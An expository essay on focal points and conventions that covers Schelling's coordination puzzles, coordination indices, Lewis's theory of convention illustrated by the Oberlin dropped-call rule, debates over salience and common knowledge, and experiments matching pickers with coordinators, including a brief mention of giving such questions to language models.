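# Focal points and conventions: how separated agents coordinate on what was fixed beforehand

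## Coordination without communication: Schelling's questions of 1960

A focal point, or Schelling point, is the option people converge on without communicating, because it stands out and each expects the others to see that it does. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a handful of puzzles. In the best known, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day. They have not been told where or when, have no prior understanding, and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is in the same position. More than half of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually all chose noon.

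Economists used the idea to explain how people settle on one arrangement when several would work, and philosophers used it to explain custom and language. AI researchers have recently given similar puzzles to language models, which share training as people share a culture. It is not obvious whether shared training helps models coordinate more than a shared culture helps people. The answer depends a good deal on how people and models solve these puzzles.

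### The game and its equilibria

The meeting in New York is a coordination game: a situation in which each player does best by fitting their choice to the others', and more than one combination of choices would work. (Schelling kept the name for games in which the players' interests coincide entirely. The wider use also takes in games where both players would rather match than miss but prefer different matches.)

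Game theorists usually predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the standard reason for relying on it. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, so they could not all go on believing it. This argument leaves a single prediction when a game has only one equilibrium, but when there are many, it gives no way to choose among them.

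In a simpler game than the New York one, two people each write down a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. In a table with one player's choices as the rows and the other's as the columns, the payoffs (what each player gets) are 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. All 100 diagonal cells are equilibria, because a player who expects the other to write 37 does best to write 37, and the same is true of any other number.

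Nothing in the payoffs distinguishes those cells from one another. Reordering the rows and columns in the same way leaves the table of ones and zeros unchanged. A rule that used only the payoffs would therefore have to treat all 100 numbers alike, which a player can do only by picking one at random with equal chances. Two players who both do this match with probability 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100, or 1/n with n options. Even so, random choice is an equilibrium, because if one player is equally likely to write any number, the other does equally well with every number and has no reason to change.

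A small difference in the payoffs can change this. Schelling compares two games with two options each. In the first, a match on either option pays both players 10. If they can't tell the options apart, they match half the time and can expect 5 each. In the second, a match on one option pays 9 and a match on the other pays 10. This difference lets the players tell the options apart, and if both use it to choose the higher payoff, they each get 10, twice what they could expect in the first game, even though one of the prizes is smaller.

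Even so, players may not reach an equilibrium that is better for all of them. In an example of Myerson's, two people each choose whether to be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 40 and the friendly one gets 0. Someone who expects aggression does better by being aggressive too, so mutual aggression is an equilibrium, although both players would prefer the friendly equilibrium. Myerson imagines two islands whose equally rational inhabitants play this game daily with the same payoffs, and one island is poor only because everyone there expects aggression. Players' expectations of one another must therefore come from something other than the payoffs, and Schelling's questions were an attempt to find out what.

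### What Schelling asked

The questions are in the third chapter of the book. In nearly all of them, the respondent had to imagine a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, or as everyone else, who was also trying to match answers.

| Task | What respondents chose |
|---|---|
| Heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three; 7 came slightly ahead of 100, with 13 third |
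| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 the upper left corner; all but 3 of the rest on the same diagonal |
| A place to meet in New York | An absolute majority the information booth at Grand Central (no count) |
| The hour for that meeting | Virtually all noon (no count) |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000; all but 3 named a power of ten |
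| Split $100 into piles A and B, as the partner does | 36 of 41 split it evenly |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, after a first in which Robinson had 29 votes, Jones 28 and three others fewer | 20 of 22 chose Robinson |
| Meet a fellow parachutist somewhere on a map | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

In the map problem, two people have parachuted into an unfamiliar area. Each has a copy of the same map and knows the other has one, but neither knows where the other landed, and they must meet quickly to be rescued. The map shows roads, buildings, a pond, and a river with a bridge over it. Schelling tried several versions of the map, and the count of 7 out of 8 comes from the version most like the one he printed.

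Schelling also asked questions about money in which the players' interests conflicted. In one, two people each write down a claim on $100. If the claims total no more than $100, each gets what they claimed; otherwise neither gets anything. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50, and two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99. He also repeated the heads-or-tails question with unequal prizes. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both said tails, the amounts were reversed. Heads was the choice of 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's, so most B's chose the answer that favoured A. If everyone had held out for the $3, no pair would have matched. Schelling calls the result substantially better than chance. That seems generous, since an A and a B drawn at random from these groups would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tossing.

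Schelling's survey was informal, and he himself speaks of an "unscientific sample". The number of respondents per question ranges from 8 to 42, and he gives no figures for the New York meeting, the best-known result. The table also doesn't show how people would have answered with nobody to match. When trying to match, 36 out of 42 people said heads. Perhaps they reasoned their way to it, or perhaps heads is just the word that comes first, in which case two people who never thought about each other would have matched about as often. Later laboratory experiments, with paid subjects and control groups, addressed this question.

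### How often two people match

The share of people who gave the commonest answer is not quite the thing one wants to know. A player in New York does not care what the majority did, only whether one particular other person turned up. The coordination index (CI) measures this. It is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If m_j of N players chose option j, then

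CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The denominator counts the ways of drawing one player and then a different one, and the numerator counts those draws in which the two agree. The "minus one" is there because nobody can have themselves as a partner.

For heads or tails, the numerator is 36 × 35 + 6 × 5 = 1,290 and the denominator is 42 × 41 = 1,722, which gives a CI of 0.75. Although 86% of the group said heads, a quarter of all possible pairs would not have won a prize.

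A CI of 0.75 is further above chance with a hundred options than with two. The normalised coordination index (NCI) allows for this by multiplying the CI by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however many options there are. Heads or tails scores 2 × 0.75 = 1.50. If 50 people choose among five options and split 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the CI is (870 + 90 + 20 + 6 + 2) / (50 × 49) = 988 / 2,450 = 0.403, and the NCI is 2.02. A pair from this second group is much less likely to match than a pair from the first, but the group has done better relative to chance.

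The grid of squares shows the same thing more strongly. Schelling does not say exactly which squares were chosen by the 17 people who did not choose the corner, but any distribution that fits his description gives a CI between 0.37 and 0.45. With sixteen squares, that is an NCI of roughly 6 or 7. Such comparisons are of limited value because the highest possible NCI equals the number of options. A group that agreed perfectly would score 2 on heads or tails and 16 on the grid.

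The NCI has no meaning for questions without a definite number of possible answers. The parachutists' map gives a CI of 42/56, again 0.75, but nobody can say how many places there are on a map. "Write any positive number" has the same problem, and its result looks more modest as a CI than it does in the table. If two people in five write 1, only about one pair in six matches on it, though that is still much better than random choice could do over an endless list.

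### Why some options stand out

Predicting the other player's choice is difficult because each prediction depends on another. Where she will go depends on where she thinks he will go, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on without end. Schelling's answer is that people instead look for a clue in the situation that both can take as the answer, and that each expects the other to be looking for too. Any clue that both recognise will do, even if it is a poor one by other standards, and any answer is "correct" if enough people give it.

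A clue must first be prominent to be recognisable. The later literature mostly calls this salience, which means standing out from the alternatives for reasons other than the payoffs. But prominence is not enough, as Schelling found when he varied the map. With one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so all met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads and met nobody. With many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. A house may well catch the eye more than a crossroads does, but if there are three equally striking houses, two people who both decide on "a house" have only a one in three chance of meeting. A player who sees this will look for something there is only one of.

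People take the same step when they try to match on a positive number. Schelling reports that people who are simply asked to pick a number favour 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. A player who is trying to match has no good way of choosing among these, so it works better to ask which number is unique. The positive numbers have a smallest member but no largest, so 1 stands out, and it is the most common choice when people try to match. If Schelling is right about the difference between the two groups (he gives no counts for the people who were merely picking), it is the best evidence in the book that people trying to match do more than report the first thing that comes to mind.

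Schelling admits that none of this amounts to a method. He thinks that finding the clue takes imagination more than logic, and that poets may be better at it than logicians. The right clue also depends on who is playing. People lost on a circular plain might well head for the centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

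If an option is focal because people choose it, and we judge its prominence and uniqueness from their choices, the explanation cannot fail. One of Schelling's own questions illustrates this problem. He wrote a version of the ballot problem in which Jones and Robinson tied at 28 votes, to show how hard it is to coordinate on a tie. Sixteen of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier on the list. The result supports the general claim that people find clues, but it is evidence against anyone's ability, including Schelling's, to predict which clue they will find. The map experiments are less open to this objection, because Schelling changed the number of houses and crossroads and the choices shifted in the direction one would expect if people choose what is unique.

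Schelling replied, in effect, that this part of game theory needs experiments. That put him at odds with the mathematical theorists of his day. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had held, in the leading textbook, that how the strategies and players are labelled should not affect the outcome. A label here is the name, position or description by which a player tells one option from another. According to Myerson, John Harsanyi wanted rational play to depend only on the payoffs. In 1988 he and Reinhard Selten published a procedure meant to select one equilibrium in every game on that basis.

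Schelling claimed that players *should* use the labels, so the disagreement is about rationality as much as about how people behave. In the game of 100 numbers, two players who consider only the payoffs win 1% of the time. Two who also notice that 1 comes first can do far better, so it would be odd to call the first pair more rational. A theory that excludes labels has to assume that rational players can't do something that Schelling's respondents did quite often. In Schelling's view, symmetry and other mathematical properties are also candidates for the focal point, and a selection rule like Harsanyi's could become one if all the players had learned it and expected one another to follow it.

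### What the players can settle before they part

Schelling also gives a more everyday example than the parachutists, in which a man loses his wife in a department store and the two have no plan for this. Small changes to the story show three different things that may already be in place when people lose touch.

The couple might have agreed explicitly at the entrance to meet at the café if they got separated. Each would then know where to go and know that the other knew. But the agreement would cover only the situations they had thought of. If the café was closed, or there was one on each floor, they would again have to guess where the other would go.

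Or they might have said nothing today, but lost each other in the same store last winter and met by the lifts. This is a precedent, a past solution to a similar problem that both of them know and that makes the matching option salient now. Relying on a precedent takes no discussion, but it is more demanding than relying on an agreement, because both have to remember the earlier occasion and see today's as another case of it. Seeing the similarity is easier in the same store than in a different one. Schelling thought precedent had an influence well beyond its logical or legal force. He cites strike settlements that later negotiators follow almost by default, and a series of Middle Eastern oil-royalty deals that converged on an even split within a few years of the Second World War. The philosopher David Lewis later made precedent central to his account of convention, a regularity people keep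 to because they expect others to, where another would have served as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his account requires no agreement, explicit or tacit.

In Schelling's own version, the couple have no plan and no previous occasion to go by, only a shared sense of what stands out. They might both choose the lost-and-found, which appeals as a bit of a joke, provided that the store has only one. Or each may try to work out where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it. Schelling tends to group precedent with clues of this kind, in a long list that also includes analogy, symmetry and accidental arrangement. A precedent does work by making something stand out, but it is worth treating separately because it fails in different circumstances. It is no use to people who have no past in common. A shared sense of what stands out can help strangers, even with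 a problem neither has met before, but only if they notice the same things.

Schelling's respondents had a good deal in common, so it is hard to judge from them how far that condition holds. He suspected that this influenced his most famous result, because his sample was in New Haven, Connecticut, and people who took the train from there to New York got off at Grand Central.

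## A dropped telephone call: Lewis on convention and precedent

Local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to go dead without warning after three minutes. For two people to finish their conversation, one had to ring back while the other waited, but they couldn't discuss who should do which. If both rang, each got the engaged tone, and if both waited, they stayed cut off. Before long the town had a rule that whoever had made the original call rang back. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used this rule from his home town to show how people can come to share an arrangement without ever agreeing on it.

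If a restored call is worth 1 to each person and anything else is worth 0, the payoffs are these:

| | You ring | You wait |
|---|---|---|
| I ring | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| I wait | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike the players in New York, who had to do the same thing, the players here have to do different things. Lewis thinks this is only a difference in how we describe the options. If the options are "ring if you made the original call" and "ring if you didn't", the players succeed when they choose the same one. This redescription is still useful because it shows that the players need a clue that gives them different parts to play, such as who made the original call. If both feel that ringing back is the obvious thing to do, both will get the engaged tone.

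Other rules would have done almost as well. The one to ring back could have been the person who received the call, the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. Lewis admits the actual rule was a little more convenient, since the original caller might still remember the number. But the inconvenience of any other rule was small compared with losing the call, so any of them could have lasted if enough people had started with it.

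Lewis built his theory on Schelling's coordination games, but he recognised that it resembled an older one by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), two men rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm "though they have never given promises to each other". Each pulls at the rate he expects of the other, and within limits the exact rate matters little. Lewis counts the rhythm as a convention, even though it holds between only two people for a few minutes and neither could easily describe it. Hume explained property, money and language in the same way, but Lewis explains in much more detail where the expectations come from.

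### From one success to a rule

Suppose Ann rings Ben, the line drops, and by luck Ann rings back while Ben waits. Three minutes later the line drops again. Lewis would expect Ann to ring and Ben to wait, because that solution now stands out as the one they reached last time. He treats precedent as one kind of salience. People have some tendency to repeat what worked unless they have a strong reason to do otherwise. Even if Ann has no such tendency, she may expect Ben to have it, or expect Ben to expect it of her, and either expectation gives her a reason to ring.

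Lewis calls these expectations about expectations "higher-order". If Ann expects Ben to expect her to ring, and knows that he wants the call back, she can work out that he will wait. She can reason the same way from what she expects him to expect her to expect. Each level gives her a separate reason to ring. Lewis doubts that people often have expectations beyond about the fourth level.

How sure Ann has to be depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, she should ring if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has a version in which each would rather the other paid. A restored call is worth 2 to the person who waited and 1 to the person who rang. If Ann thinks Ben will wait with probability p, ringing is worth p to her and waiting is worth 2(1 − p), so she should ring only if p is above two-thirds. Ben should wait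 if he thinks the probability that Ann will ring is above one-third, so a weak precedent might be enough for him but not for her. In some games no realistic amount of confidence is enough. For example, Lewis would not send $10 to a hypothetical millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep the money if even one does not.

It makes no difference how a precedent came about. The first success may have been luck, or may never have happened. If I told you a story yesterday about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, and we lose each other in the subway today, we may both go to Charles Street, whether or not either of us believed the story. We only need to know the story and expect each other to think of it.

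People across a town can coordinate by precedent without knowing the same past cases. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, the economist Robert Sugden sets out how a resident of Oberlin might reason on Lewis's account when a call he has received drops. The resident remembers that in earlier cases he rang back if he had made the call and waited if he had not, and that this always worked. He infers that other people must have been following the same pattern, and that he should now wait unless he can think of a reason not to. He then considers that the caller also lives in Oberlin, has had similar experiences and has probably noticed the same pattern. He therefore expects the caller to ring back, which gives him a further reason to wait. When the call resumes, both can remember one more case in which the pattern worked.

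### The definition, tested on the telephone

Lewis began with a rough definition and then revised it. In the revised version, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises among them,

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
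4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but at most one person do;
5. everyone would also prefer that everyone conform to some other regularity, incompatible with this one, provided that all but at most one person did.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The Oberlin example does not quite meet the requirement that everyone conform, because Lewis says only that residents "usually" did. His final definition allows exceptions, but some critics think even that is too strict. In an example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle where the convention is to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although few people still do. Under Lewis's definition, this is no longer a convention.

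The second clause, about expectations, distinguishes people who follow a convention from people whose behaviour merely fits it. A child who redials whenever the line goes dead, without thinking about what the other person will do, behaves as the Oberlin rule requires. But Lewis would not count her as a party to the convention, because she is not relying on anyone else to conform.

Whether the two people have roughly the same preferences depends on how much a call costs relative to the value of the conversation. If the conversation is worth 20 and ringing back costs 1, the caller gets 19 and the other person gets 20 if they reconnect, and both get nothing if they don't, so they agree about almost everything that matters. With payoffs of 1 and 2, this is less clear. Lewis doesn't say exactly how similar their preferences must be.

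The fourth clause requires more than a Nash equilibrium. If Ben is waiting, Ann must want to ring, and Ben must also want her to, as he does in Oberlin. Lewis contrasts this with a group who all dress alike, though many of them would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Nobody wants to dress differently, so the group is in equilibrium, but their uniformity isn't a convention because many of them would be glad if somebody else dressed differently. The clause also raises a problem for one of Lewis's own examples. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and otherwise each does better to catch rabbits alone. Under his first definition, Lewis counted everyone catching rabbits as a convention. But a man catching rabbits gets the same meal whatever the last hunter does, so he has no preference about whether that hunter catches rabbits too. The philosopher Seumas Miller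 concludes that rabbit-catching fails the revised definition.

The Oberlin practice meets the last clause because the person who received the call could have been the one to ring back. The difficulty is that Lewis also requires people to know that there is an alternative. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that its members still speak that language by convention, because they could have learned another with about the same effort and because their language arose by historical accident. This seems right, but Lewis could meet the objection by requiring only that an alternative exist, whether or not anyone knows of it.

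### How an agreement becomes a convention

Oberlin's rule arose without an agreement, but a convention can also begin with one. Lewis describes four men who camp together and keep searching the same ground for firewood. They agree that Morgan will look to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. At first each man may go his way because he promised to. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has taken Morgan's place. Each still goes in his own direction because he expects the others to go in theirs and wants ground to himself. According to Lewis, the regularity becomes a convention as the promises lose their force.

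The agreement and the later habit both work by giving the men matching expectations, but an agreement does so sooner and more firmly. Each man hears the others say what they intend to do and sees that they have heard him. They don't need to promise anything, since stating their intentions is enough if everyone will want to act on them when the time comes. A promise can remove the coordination problem altogether. If Ann has promised Ben that she will ring back, and would rather do anything than break her word, she will ring no matter what she expects him to do, so he only needs to wait.

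Lewis wanted an account of convention that didn't require agreement because his teacher W. V. Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention, since people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Bertrand Russell had mocked the idea of a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" settling what to call a cow. If a lucky success can serve as a precedent, no such meeting is needed. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe how this would likely happen. People do whatever occurs to them, similar people sometimes choose the same thing, and each success makes the next one easier.

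Part of the agreement can still be lost when people forget it, because precedent passes on only what they have acted on. Suppose the campers had also agreed that if one of them fell ill, his neighbours would divide his side between them. If nobody fell ill while they remembered this, Thomas could never have seen them do it. He would have learned where to go on an ordinary day, but not what to do when Jones has a fever.

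### Common knowledge from one public event

Lewis argues that people can reach common knowledge by starting from a single event that is open to everyone. They don't have to go through an endless list of thoughts about other people's thoughts, which nobody could do. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2003) reconstructs his argument more formally. Later theorists mostly define common knowledge by what people know about one another's knowledge, whereas Lewis, on this reading, also explains how people could come to have it.

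Suppose that Ann and Ben meet in the street, and each hears the other say that the caller should ring back if the line drops. Call this event E, and let B be the proposition that the caller will ring back. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. If E happened, Ann and Ben both have reason to believe that it did.
2. If either has reason to believe that E happened, that person also has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it.
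3. If either has reason to believe that E happened, that person also has reason to believe B.
4. They share standards of reasoning. If E gives Ann reason to believe something, she also has reason to believe that it would give Ben reason to believe the same thing, and likewise for Ben.

R(Ann, X) means "Ann has reason to believe X". Ann was there, so she has reason to believe that E happened and therefore that the caller will ring back, which gives R(Ann, B). She saw Ben listening, so she also has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that E happened. Since they share standards, she has reason to believe that E supports B for him as it does for her. Together these give R(Ann, R(Ben, B)). Ann has reason to believe that Ben can take the same step about her, which gives R(Ann, R(Ben, R(Ann, B))), and she could continue this way indefinitely.

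She doesn't have to, because she has reason to believe these things whether or not she ever thinks of them. In *Common Knowledge and Convention* (2008), Giacomo Sillari argues that Lewis's notion is therefore properly "common reason to believe". This requires much less than an infinite number of actual beliefs.

The fourth assumption is that Ben drew the same conclusions from the conversation as Ann did. This could be false even if both heard every word and each knew the other was present. Ben might, for instance, have taken "the caller" to mean whoever had made the most recent attempt.

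### Whether salience gives anyone a reason

Lewis's explanation of precedent depends on his explanation of salience. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) asked whether salience gives a perfectly rational player any reason to act. In her example, a kidnapper has put two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple, and they will go free only if they press the same colour. Both then hear a radio report over the loudspeaker about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, waiters' jackets and even the food will be red.

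Red now stands out to both of them, and both know this. They also know that they are both rational and want to live, but they have no other relevant information. Sally should press red if Joe will. To work out whether he will, she considers his position and finds that he should press red if she will. Repeating this reasoning doesn't help, and neither do probabilities, because she has no reason to think that Joe is more likely to press red than blue. Gilbert thinks most people would press red, but not because they are rational.

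The philosopher Jane Heal had argued the opposite in 1978, against Lewis. She held that players in a similar colour-matching game have good reason to choose what is salient, because doing so is the only way to coordinate, or the easiest and most reliable way. Gilbert answers that Sally and Joe would go free just as surely if they both pressed blue. Heal's argument works only if people already tend to choose what is salient, an assumption she had wanted to avoid.

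Another philosopher, David Gauthier, had suggested in 1975 that players can think of themselves as having only two options, either going for whatever is salient or choosing at random among all the possibilities. If Sally and Joe think this way and both press red, they match for certain. If either chooses at random, they match one time in four, whatever the other does. Pressing red is then never worse than choosing at random and is sometimes better. But they could make the same argument for blue by taking their options to be pressing blue or choosing at random. Gilbert objects that Sally has reason to see her options Gauthier's way only if she has reason to think that Joe will, which is the problem they started with.

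In another version, the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will do anything to avoid it. Red stands out more than ever, but pressing it would be foolish.

Gilbert's argument seems sound, but Lewis can accept it because he never claimed to derive the choice from rationality alone. He assumed that people may tend to choose what is salient as a last resort, or at least expect one another to. Gilbert presents her argument as support for his position against his followers. If Sally believes that Joe has this tendency, she has a good reason to press red. Joe would have the same reason if he believed this of Sally, even if neither had the tendency and both beliefs were wrong. Gilbert thinks it more likely that people feel some pull towards red, suppose that others feel it too, and see no reason to resist.

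Sugden gives a different answer on Schelling's behalf. Schelling wanted rules that help real players do well against the people they meet, and a player who knows how people usually behave would be silly to ignore it. Others have replied that Sally and Joe should each ask what they ought to do as a team, which lets them evaluate "both press red" directly as an option. On any of these views, two players need to share more than the ability to reason. Gilbert points out that we might meet rational beings without human psychology, and we could not assume that they would press red.

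### Conventions without common knowledge

Another objection is that Lewis's common-knowledge condition is too demanding, because people can have a convention without meeting it. The economist Ken Binmore argued that hardly anything can become common knowledge in a large society. If conventions required it, new ones would be almost impossible. Oberlin's several thousand telephone users could not all meet in the street and see each other listening, as Ann and Ben can, yet their rule took hold soon after the cut-offs began.

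Lewis argues that a driver who has travelled all over the United States and has always seen people drive on the right can infer that an oncoming stranger has seen much the same, even if they have never seen any of the same cars. This explains how a large population could have common reason to believe in an old convention without any public event, but it is less help with new conventions. In its first months, the Oberlin rule must have been restoring calls for some people who had seen two or three dropped calls and had no idea what their neighbours had seen, even though it was not yet a convention on Lewis's definition.

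The philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models to argue that conventions can arise with no such reasoning. In the telephone case, suppose that 60% of a town follow the habit "ring back if you made the call" and 40% follow the opposite habit. Two people restore their call only if they have the same habit, so the more common habit works 60% of the time and the other 40%. Suppose also that people don't think about what others will do but simply copy what works, so that each habit's share next year is proportional to its present share multiplied by its success rate. The larger group then grows from 60% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, in the first year, and to 84%, 96% and 99.8% in the next three. Almost the whole town ends up following Oberlin's rule, although nobody has formed an expectation about anyone else.

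Skyrms also proposed that a convention is a "correlated equilibrium", in which the players base their actions on a signal they all receive. Drivers at a junction use a traffic light in this way. In Oberlin, the signal is the fact that Ann placed the call, which both people know and which determines who calls back and who waits.

One response is that these cases are coordination but not convention. Lepore and Stone make this point about honeybees, which dance to signal where nectar is. A different dance might have served the bees as well, but if the dance is innate, no individual bee could have used a different one. This argument is harder to apply to people who copy their neighbours' habits, since they could have copied something else. Sillari suggests a compromise: common knowledge may well belong in an accurate description of the conventions people have, but a theory of why it is rational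 to keep to them can do without it. That seems about right for a convention in its usual setting. Expectations become more important in an unusual setting, because people can't infer from a habit of responding to one situation how others will respond to a different one.

### One history, two continuations

Lewis noticed a difficulty in his own account. On Monday Ann rings Ben, the line drops, and Ann rings back. On Tuesday Ben rings Ann and the line drops again. They remember Monday equally well, and both want to do what they did then. But they could describe what happened on Monday either as the original caller ringing back or as Ann ringing back. On Tuesday, Ben would ring back under the first description and Ann under the second.

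| | Ben thinks "the caller rings back" | Ben thinks "Ann rings back" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann thinks "the caller rings back" | Ben rings and Ann waits: restored | Both wait: silence |
| Ann thinks "Ann rings back" | Both ring: engaged tone | Ann rings and Ben waits: restored |

Ann and Ben have the same history and both want to follow it, but they fail to coordinate in two of the four cells. The table has the same form as the original problem, except that they now have to match interpretations of what happened on Monday. Monday's events fit both interpretations, so Ann and Ben can't use them to choose between the two.

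More experience helps. If Ben rings on Wednesday, loses the call and rings back successfully, "Ann rings back" no longer fits everything that has happened, but "the caller rings back" does. If Ann is the older of the two, Wednesday's call also rules out "the older one rings back". Lewis thinks one advantage of having several precedents is that the differences between them show which similarities to ignore, so ten varied cases are more useful than a hundred in which Ann made every call.

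But however many cases there are, more than one rule will fit them. Sugden connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if people examine it before a certain future date and find it green, or examine it later and find it blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. In the same way, every restored call in Oberlin's history fits the rule "until today the caller rings back, and from tomorrow the caller waits", though nobody would follow that rule.

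Lewis answers that people find some analogies natural and ignore the rest, and that fortunately they mostly find the same ones natural. Sugden believes that this can solve Goodman's puzzle in general, but he admits that this isn't obvious, because conventions have a special feature that makes the answer work more easily for them. If everyone in Oberlin finds "the caller rings back" the natural way to continue, they will all continue that way and so make their own prediction come true, whereas an emerald's colour doesn't depend on what people expect. For the same reason, even a very strange rule would work perfectly well for people who all found it natural.

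This makes it hard to tell from past success whether two people will agree about a new kind of case. Sugden gives another example, in which two cars approach a crossroads. In some places the driver who will arrive first has priority, in others the driver on the major road, and in others the driver coming from the right. Suppose two drivers learned in a town where the car on the major road always happened to come from the right. One learned to give way to the major road, and the other to give way to the right. They could pass each other safely for years without discovering that they followed different rules, until they met at a junction where the car on the minor road came from the right.

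## Matching games in Amsterdam and Nottingham: how people find the same answer

Most of Schelling's respondents said heads, but he never found out how many would have said it if they hadn't been trying to match someone. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put questions like his to two groups. The 88 "pickers" could give any answer they liked. The 90 "coordinators" earned money if they gave the same answer as a partner they didn't know and couldn't talk to.

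| Task | Pickers' commonest answer | Coordinators' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |
| A flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| A day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| A colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| A year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% |
| A positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |

The coordinators said heads about as often as Schelling's respondents had, but most of the pickers also said heads. Two pickers drawn at random would have matched 63% of the time and two coordinators 77% of the time, so trying to match made fairly little difference. It made far more difference when people named a boy. John was only just the most common name among the pickers, but half of the coordinators chose it.

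In the last three rows, the most common answer differed between pickers and coordinators. Pickers favored blue, while coordinators favored red. Many of the pickers were probably born around 1971, which made it a natural year to write down but a poor guide to what a stranger would write. For numbers, 1 was the most common answer only among people trying to match, as Schelling had said without giving counts.

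Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways in which an option can be salient. It has primary salience if it comes to mind or appeals to people who are merely picking, as 7 does. It has secondary salience if people expect it to have primary salience for others. And it has what they called Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead two people who both used it to the same answer. "Write the smallest number" is such a rule, and it works even if nobody likes the number 1 or thinks that anyone else does.

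The change from 7 to 1 looks like evidence for Schelling salience, but the coordinators may have written 1 because they wrongly thought most people would pick it. To rule this out, an experimenter has to ask people what they expect others to pick.

### Two routes to an answer

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, to try to decide between two theories of how people match. One Amsterdam question offered a choice of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. The two theories predict different answers to it.

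Level-k theory starts from level-0 players, who don't think about their partners at all. Suppose that 30% of them pick Berlin, 25% Madrid, 20% Lisbon, 15% Brussels and 10% Mannheim (these shares are invented). A level-1 player believes that her partner is at level 0, so she picks Berlin, which gives her the best chance of a match, 30%. A level-2 player believes that his partner is at level 1, so he also picks Berlin, and so does everybody at higher levels.

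Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but its level-2 players believe that some partners are at level 0 and the rest at level 1. They still choose Berlin, because it is the most common choice at both levels. Under either theory, players who think ahead choose Berlin over Mannheim, so the only players who choose Mannheim are a tenth of those at level 0.

Real players don't know what share of people pick each answer. If half of the level-1 players believe that most people pick Berlin and the other half believe that most pick Madrid, they will split the same way when they try to match. The theories therefore predict that people trying to match will give much the same answers as people guessing what others picked.

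In team reasoning, a player instead asks which rule would serve both players best if they both followed it, and then does her own part. With the shares above, "choose the city you like best" would produce a match 22.5% of the time, which is the sum of the squared shares. "Choose the city most people would pick" would work half the time if players were evenly divided between Berlin and Madrid. "Choose the one that isn't a capital" would work every time if both players noticed that Mannheim is the only non-capital. A team reasoner therefore chooses Mannheim, even though she knows hardly anybody would pick it.

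Team reasoning departs from the usual theory of rational choice, in which each player takes the other's behaviour as given and looks for the best reply. Some people also used it to answer Gilbert's puzzle about Sally and Joe and the coloured buttons. It doesn't fully remove her difficulty, because choosing Mannheim is a good idea only if the partner also reasons as a team and comes up with the same rule. But for a theory of how people actually play, whether partners do this is a question for experiment.

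### What people did in the two cities

About 50 people took part in each city, and each experiment had 14 questions, with a short list of possible answers to each. The experimenters used three instructions. In the pick task, people chose whichever option they liked. In the guess task, they tried to predict what another person had picked. In the coordinate task, they tried to match somebody who was also trying to match them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, who later gave the same questions to language models, report these normalised coordination indices (NCIs) for the human players:

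| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

Random choice gives an NCI of about 1. On a question with five options, 37% of pairs would match at an NCI of 1.85 and 44% at an NCI of 2.18.

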